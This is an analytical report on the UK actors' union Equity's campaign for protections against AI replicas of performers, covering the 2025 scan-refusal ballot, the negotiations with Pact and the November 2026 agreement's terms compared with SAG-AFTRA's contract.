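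Equity then widened its case beyond performers. On 30 September Nandy promised the Labour conference that she would tackle abusive and non-consensual images. In the response published by Equity (2026), Fleming welcomed the promise and called for personality rights, arguing that anyone could fall victim to a malicious replica.

The union made the same case in an open letter to Nandy, which drew wide press coverage on 30 November. Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Olivia Colman were among those who signed it. Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*, reported more than 6,000 signatures. In the letter, published as Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, the signatories said replicas were undermining performers' livelihoods, spreading sexualised videos of women and harming democracy. They wanted everyone to have rights over their voice, mannerisms,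 movements and likeness.

They also wrote that "there are no protections in place", which is not true. Mishcon de Reya's *When AI impersonates* (2025) set out several laws that victims can use, including defamation and data protection, as well as a criminal ban on sharing intimate deepfakes without consent. But CMS noted that many non-consensual replicas fall outside the criminal offences. For example, a company that clones an actor's voice to sell cars has probably not committed a criminal offence.

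The promised consultation had still not opened when the press reported the letter. The department said on 30 November that the consultation would begin before the end of the year.

### Who would own a likeness

Equity's proposal would give professional performers more rights than everyone else. According to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), performers would have a property right in their likeness, which they could license for agreed uses and periods. Everyone could object to unauthorised replicas and false attribution. A teacher, for example, could stop a company from using a copy of her voice without permission. Neither she nor a performer would need to be famous, whereas someone suing for passing off usually has to be.

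The division reflects the fact that performers earn their living from their faces and voices, but it would be hard to apply. Someone would have to decide whether a part-time model or a popular video blogger counts as a professional. A teacher who can refuse permission can also, in practice, charge for it.

Pavis had warned MPs that any new right must not be transferable. She said that if performers could sell it, media companies and platforms would acquire it and would be "running the show". Budd, who spoke next, recommended Guernsey's system as inspiration. There, a person registers an image right, which becomes property that the owner can license (let someone else use) or assign (transfer to a new owner). Equity's 2022 report had mentioned both features without objecting to either, and had noted that image rights companies on the island made many of the registrations.

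An assignable right could leave a performer worse off. If a producer got her to sign it over along with her other rights, the producer would own her likeness and could stop her from licensing a replica to anyone else. Buy-out clauses already work this way for performances. Equity's 2026 proposal, which provides for licences limited to agreed uses and periods, is closer to what Pavis wanted.

A licence can do the same damage as an assignment if it is exclusive, permanent and covers every use. Parliament would therefore need to limit what performers could license, as well as forbidding them to assign the right. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, would bar people from assigning the right during their lifetime and limit a licence to ten years. Budd had asked for a similar safeguard when he said moral rights should be unwaivable. These limits would cost some performers money, since a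 star might get more for a permanent deal, but most have too little bargaining power to benefit from the freedom to sign one.

The right would also need exceptions for satire, news and drama about real people. Equity has reason to want these written carefully, because it represents comedians and variety artists, some of whom make a living by imitating other people's voices and mannerisms. A right that covered only computer-generated replicas would not affect a stage impressionist's live act. It is less clear what should happen when an impressionist uses software to make the impression more convincing.

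## Refusing to be scanned, and the deal with producers

Film and television producers could promise by contract to get performers' consent and pay them, so Equity did not need to wait for Parliament to define a likeness before asking for those terms. Pact could negotiate for most producers at once, but AI companies had no equivalent body. Budd said in UKTN's *UK arts union 'ready' to strike if AI agreements aren't reached* in February 2024 that Equity had held introductory conversations with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and with similar firms. But each company had its own terms, and he called the field "all very fragmented".

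Budd also told UKTN that Equity was "industrial [action] ready". The Hollywood actors' strike had ended three months earlier after 118 days, and AI had been one of its main points of dispute. Equity did not start talks with Pact on AI until about the middle of 2024, so Budd was describing what the union might do if those talks failed.

Budd was more conciliatory that December, six months into the talks. An MP on the Culture, Media and Sport Committee asked whether there would be more strikes in the screen industries. Ed Newton-Rex answered first and mentioned British artists who had said they would strike over AI. Budd agreed that most performers were pessimistic, and said AI was members' top priority for the negotiations, but he made no threat. He told the committee that both sides wanted a framework based on consent and compensation, and that he hoped to have one in the new year, though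 it took almost two years.

### AI as a question for all workers

In September 2025, with the talks still unresolved, Fleming took the argument to the Trades Union Congress, the annual meeting of Britain's unions. In his article for the occasion, *This isn’t innovation, it’s exploitation*, he called AI "not just a new tool, but a new mode of ownership". A producer usually has to hire an actor again for another scene, which gives her bargaining power. She loses it if the producer can pay once for a scan and use it forever. Fleming called such a contract "an act of dispossession" and asked other unions to support Equity because the same thing could happen to their members.

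He did not explain how the argument would work outside the arts. Performers have legal rights in recordings of their work and often collect royalties, while most employees have neither. His line that "our bodies, voices, and identities are not for sale" also fitted poorly with Equity's policy, which was to help members license replicas on good terms.

In another Morning Star article, *Technology should be used to better serve workers*, Fleming defended the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. He said they objected to machinery used "in a fraudulent and deceitful manner" to cut jobs and pay, not to progress itself. Refusing to be scanned fits this argument, because performers would keep working with cameras and visual effects and would refuse only scanning until producers agreed terms for it.

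### What a scan is for

To scan a performer, a crew captures her face or body from many angles, and software combines the images into a three-dimensional model. Effects artists can then put her face on a stunt double, or place her in a shot too dangerous to film. Pact said some kinds of production had used scanning long before generative AI. Its spokesperson said producers told cast members when and why they were being scanned, most commonly for editing, and obeyed the law on storing the scans.

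Performers were more worried about what happened to the data afterwards. The Guardian reported that actors feared the data would be used to train AI models that could eventually take their work. The actor Olivia Williams suggested treating a scan like a nude scene, for which an actor's contract limits how the producer can use the footage. The production could use the scan only in the scene it was made for, and would have to delete every copy after editing that scene.

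Refusing to be scanned would have put more pressure on some producers than others. "The majority of productions don't scan cast," Pact's spokesperson told Screen Daily, and those productions could have carried on as normal. A fantasy series with hundreds of effects shots would have been disrupted, because its effects team needs to scan actors while they are on set and in costume. If an actor refuses, the producer has to redesign the shots or find another way to make them. Such productions tend to be expensive, and many have American funding, which may be why Fleming addressed his demands to "the US streamers" as well as to Pact.

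Refusing to be scanned also has a weakness that will probably grow. Actors who refuse are still filmed, and software can build a replica from ordinary footage. Martin Adams of Metaphysic had told MPs that the software needed less and less data to do this.

### The December 2025 ballot

By early December 2025 Equity was asking its film and television members whether they would refuse to be scanned. Rumney (2025), in *Equity Conducting Indicative Ballot of Members Over AI*, told Pact's members that the negotiations had been "constructive" overall, but two weeks later Fleming called them a stalemate.

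Equity asked performers whether they were prepared "to refuse to be digitally scanned" in order to secure AI protections, according to C21Media's *UK performers prepared to take industrial action over AI in landslide vote*. It put the question to the actors, stunt performers and dancers who had worked under a Pact agreement since 2021. Screen Daily gave their number as 7,746, while the trade publication IBC gave 7,732. Fleming announced at Equity's headquarters on 18 December that 99.6 per cent had voted yes, on a turnout of 75.1 per cent. That means about 5,800 people voted, about two dozen of them against.

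The turnout is more informative than the majority. Equity had never before balloted this whole section of its membership, and three-quarters of it responded, compared with the 12.5 per cent of members who had voted for general secretary seven months earlier. The near-unanimity is less surprising, since many of these performers worked on productions that did not scan anyone, so they would have given up nothing by refusing. Even those who expected a scan were only saying what they were prepared to do.

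The ballot was only indicative, so it did not authorise anyone to refuse a scan. Equity planned to send Pact the result and demand a better offer, and to hold a statutory ballot if Pact still refused, according to The Canary's *Equity film and TV performers demand AI protections in 99% vote* (2025).

Fleming nevertheless said the result showed that performers were "willing to significantly disrupt production", and told Pact and the streamers to "step away from the brink". He wanted terms that would "build on, not merely replicate" those SAG-AFTRA had won after its 2023 strike. He also said the union still believed it could negotiate a settlement.

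### What Pact was refusing

Pact said the AI terms it had already offered Equity matched those that performers had abroad. It complained that Equity wanted "future-facing protections that extend beyond the established safeguards". The dispute was therefore largely over whether the terms on offer were enough.

Equity's main extra demand was that producers, content owners and any third party get a performer's informed consent before using her data to train AI. Pact replied that it was hard to agree on such things when the future was so uncertain. Uncertainty is a reasonable objection to fixing a price, since nobody knew what a performance would be worth as training data in five years, but a weaker one to requiring consent, which does not depend on a forecast. Producers probably also hesitated because promising that no third party would train on a performance would mean imposing the same condition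 on every distributor and streaming service that handled it.

In January 2026 Pact made an improved offer by Equity's deadline. According to the Morning Star, Equity said the offer included new wording on AI, and Fleming credited members' determination. He said Equity would still move to a statutory ballot if the protections were not good enough. Sky News' *Actors' union offered better deal over AI protections* (2026) reported that any action would affect "upcoming productions", which would have spared those already filming.

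The timing supports Fleming's account. After 18 months of talks, Pact improved its offer within weeks of the ballot. But a deal took another ten months, and by then Equity had a second argument from the United States.

### The American contract

SAG-AFTRA members ratified a new film and television contract with the American studios on 4 June 2026. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) put the majority at 91.42 per cent. Dalton's Associated Press report, *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026), put turnout at about 19 per cent. Fleming congratulated the union on a contract ratified by "an overwhelming number of their members", though only about one eligible member in six had voted for it.

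The contract added to what SAG-AFTRA had won in 2023. It explicitly covered "no-scan" replicas, which producers make without scanning the performer. This matters because, as Adams said, a rule that covered only scans would get easier to avoid as software became able to make replicas from footage. According to the law firm Wiggin, producers must also get consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language, and must protect replicas from unauthorised access and copying. The studios also committed to "strongly favouring human performances" over synthetic ones.

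Equity had sent a delegation to Los Angeles in April to watch the negotiations. While there, it also met producers covered by the Pact agreement, The Canary (2026) reported. Fleming now described the American terms as "a clear global minimum standard", and Equity said it would accept nothing less.

Six months earlier, Pact had used the terms in other countries as a reason not to go further. Once the American terms improved, the same comparison helped Equity, because a studio that had just accepted these rules in Los Angeles would have found it awkward to call them unworkable in London. But a minimum standard is a more modest goal than Fleming's demand in December to build on the American terms.

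Equity reached a smaller agreement the same month. It negotiated the deal with TAC, the trade body for independent television producers in Wales, to cover productions commissioned by the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C, according to Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI*. Under the agreement, producers may not digitally recreate or reuse a performer's voice, likeness or performance without prior informed consent. Members who voted approved it unanimously, and it lasts until the end of 2027. It showed that some British producers would accept a consent requirement in a collective agreement, though TAC's members had far less at stake than the makers of effects-heavy films.

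### The terms announced in November 2026

Equity and Pact announced their deal in mid-November. Equity called it the first collective AI protection for performers in UK film and television, according to C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers*. The Welsh agreement had come first, at least for television, but the Pact deal would cover far more work.

Equity's public summary left out the detailed AI terms. The Guardian reported them, and EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) relayed its account. A producer would need a performer's permission for each project that used her replica, and would have to pay her for that use. The producer could give access to the replica only to people with a legitimate business need.

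Under the consent rule, an actor who agrees to a replica for one film has not agreed to appear in its sequel. Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026) contrasted this with "blanket consent", the kind of permission that a buy-out clause can include. The limit on access addresses the risk that a scan will circulate among effects companies and other contractors until nobody knows who has a copy.

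Producers also could not use a replica during a strike "in any circumstance where consent is required for such use". Without this rule, a studio might finish a film with replicas of the striking actors, which would make a strike much less effective. But the rule covers only uses that require consent. If the agreement allows some uses without it, such as minor corrections in editing, producers could presumably continue with those during a strike.

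The AI terms were part of a three-year package on pay and conditions. Minimum fees would rise by 24.1 per cent on films with budgets above £50 million, by 13.5 per cent on those between £30 million and £50 million, and by 9 per cent in television. The agreement would cover 10 years of television use instead of 15, so that performers would receive secondary payments sooner. Casting directors would have to give actors at least 72 hours to prepare a self-tape, an audition that the actor films at home.

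Creamer reported that the agreement covers featured artists and stunt performers. Supporting artists, or extras, are in neither group. Budd had told MPs that they were among the first to lose work to AI. Unless another agreement protects them, a producer could fill a crowd scene with their replicas on whatever terms they had individually signed.

### Training and deletion

The offer did not meet the demand that had most divided Equity from Pact. Equity told members that the offer contained no explicit protection against using their performances to train AI. Pact had assured the union in December 2025 that it would "keep the dialogue open", but that assurance gave performers no enforceable rights.

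The missing clause does not give producers permission to train on performances. Performers' rights and data protection law still apply, and an actor's own contract may limit what the producer acquired. But the actor would have to rely on those laws despite their uncertainties, when a clause in the agreement would have settled the matter. The rules on replicas might not help her either, because a producer could follow all of them and still license its archive to a developer, whose model might then generate characters that don't resemble any particular person.

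Reports of the deal also mention no guarantee that producers will delete a scan or replica once a project is finished. Even when access is limited, someone may steal the file or buy the company that holds it. Producers have some reason to keep scans, since they may need them for reshoots or a sequel. Data protection law already forbids them to keep personal data for longer than they need it, but they first decide how long that is. The deletion rule that Williams proposed would have taken most of that decision away from them.

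### The claim to have the best terms

Fleming announced the deal as "the best AI provisions in the business", but comparing its reported terms with the American ones does not support that claim.

The American rules on consent are more detailed. Since 2023, SAG-AFTRA's members have generally had to consent to each use of a replica. A producer can get consent for several episodes at once, but must identify each one and give a reasonably specific description of what the replica will do in it, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*. If the plan changes, the producer has to ask again. Reports of the Pact deal mention only consent for each project. If a whole television series counts as one project, an actor might agree at the start to scenes that nobody has written yet.

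Payment is harder to compare. The rule Adams had praised to MPs comes from the 2023 American contract, which ties the fee to the number of days the performer would have worked on the same scene (Lewis Silkin, 2023). British performers would also be paid, but press reports gave no rate. If the rate is low, British producers will have more reason than American ones to press actors to consent.

The two contracts look similar on security, and both favour human performance in general terms. The reports of the British deal do not mention replicas made without a scan or dubbing, which the 2026 American contract covers explicitly. The rule on strikes is a gain for Equity, though SAG-AFTRA's separate video game contract already suspends a performer's consent during a lawful strike.

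Neither union had solved the problem of AI training through a contract when Equity set out to do better. In its guidance on the 2023 contract, SAG-AFTRA told members that it could revisit the question if American courts and the copyright office found that training required consent. It also admitted that a producer could refuse to hire someone who would not agree to a replica. No reported term of the Pact deal would prevent producers from doing the same in Britain.

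Fleming may have been thinking of stronger wording than the press reported. He may also have meant only the British business, where the only obvious rival was Equity's own agreement in Wales. But he was recommending the offer to members when he made the claim, and the published terms suggest that Equity got close to the American standard but didn't exceed it. That is still a considerable improvement on the existing Pact agreement, which had no AI terms.

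### The members' vote

Almost 8,000 members could vote on the offer between 16 and 30 November, and Equity urged them to accept it. They voted on the whole package, so a stunt performer who thought the AI terms too weak could reject them only by also rejecting her pay rise. Even a large majority would therefore be weak evidence of what members thought of the AI terms.

The ballot closed at noon on 30 November, the day the open letter to Lisa Nandy made the news. No result was public by 5 December. If members rejected the offer, Equity would have to resume negotiating with Pact, and could revive its threat of a statutory ballot. If they accepted it, the agreement would run from January 2027 to the end of 2029, and Equity would probably have to wait until then for another full negotiation over training. The four-year American contract should expire some months later, so next time Equity may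 have to bargain before SAG-AFTRA does, without a newer American deal to cite.
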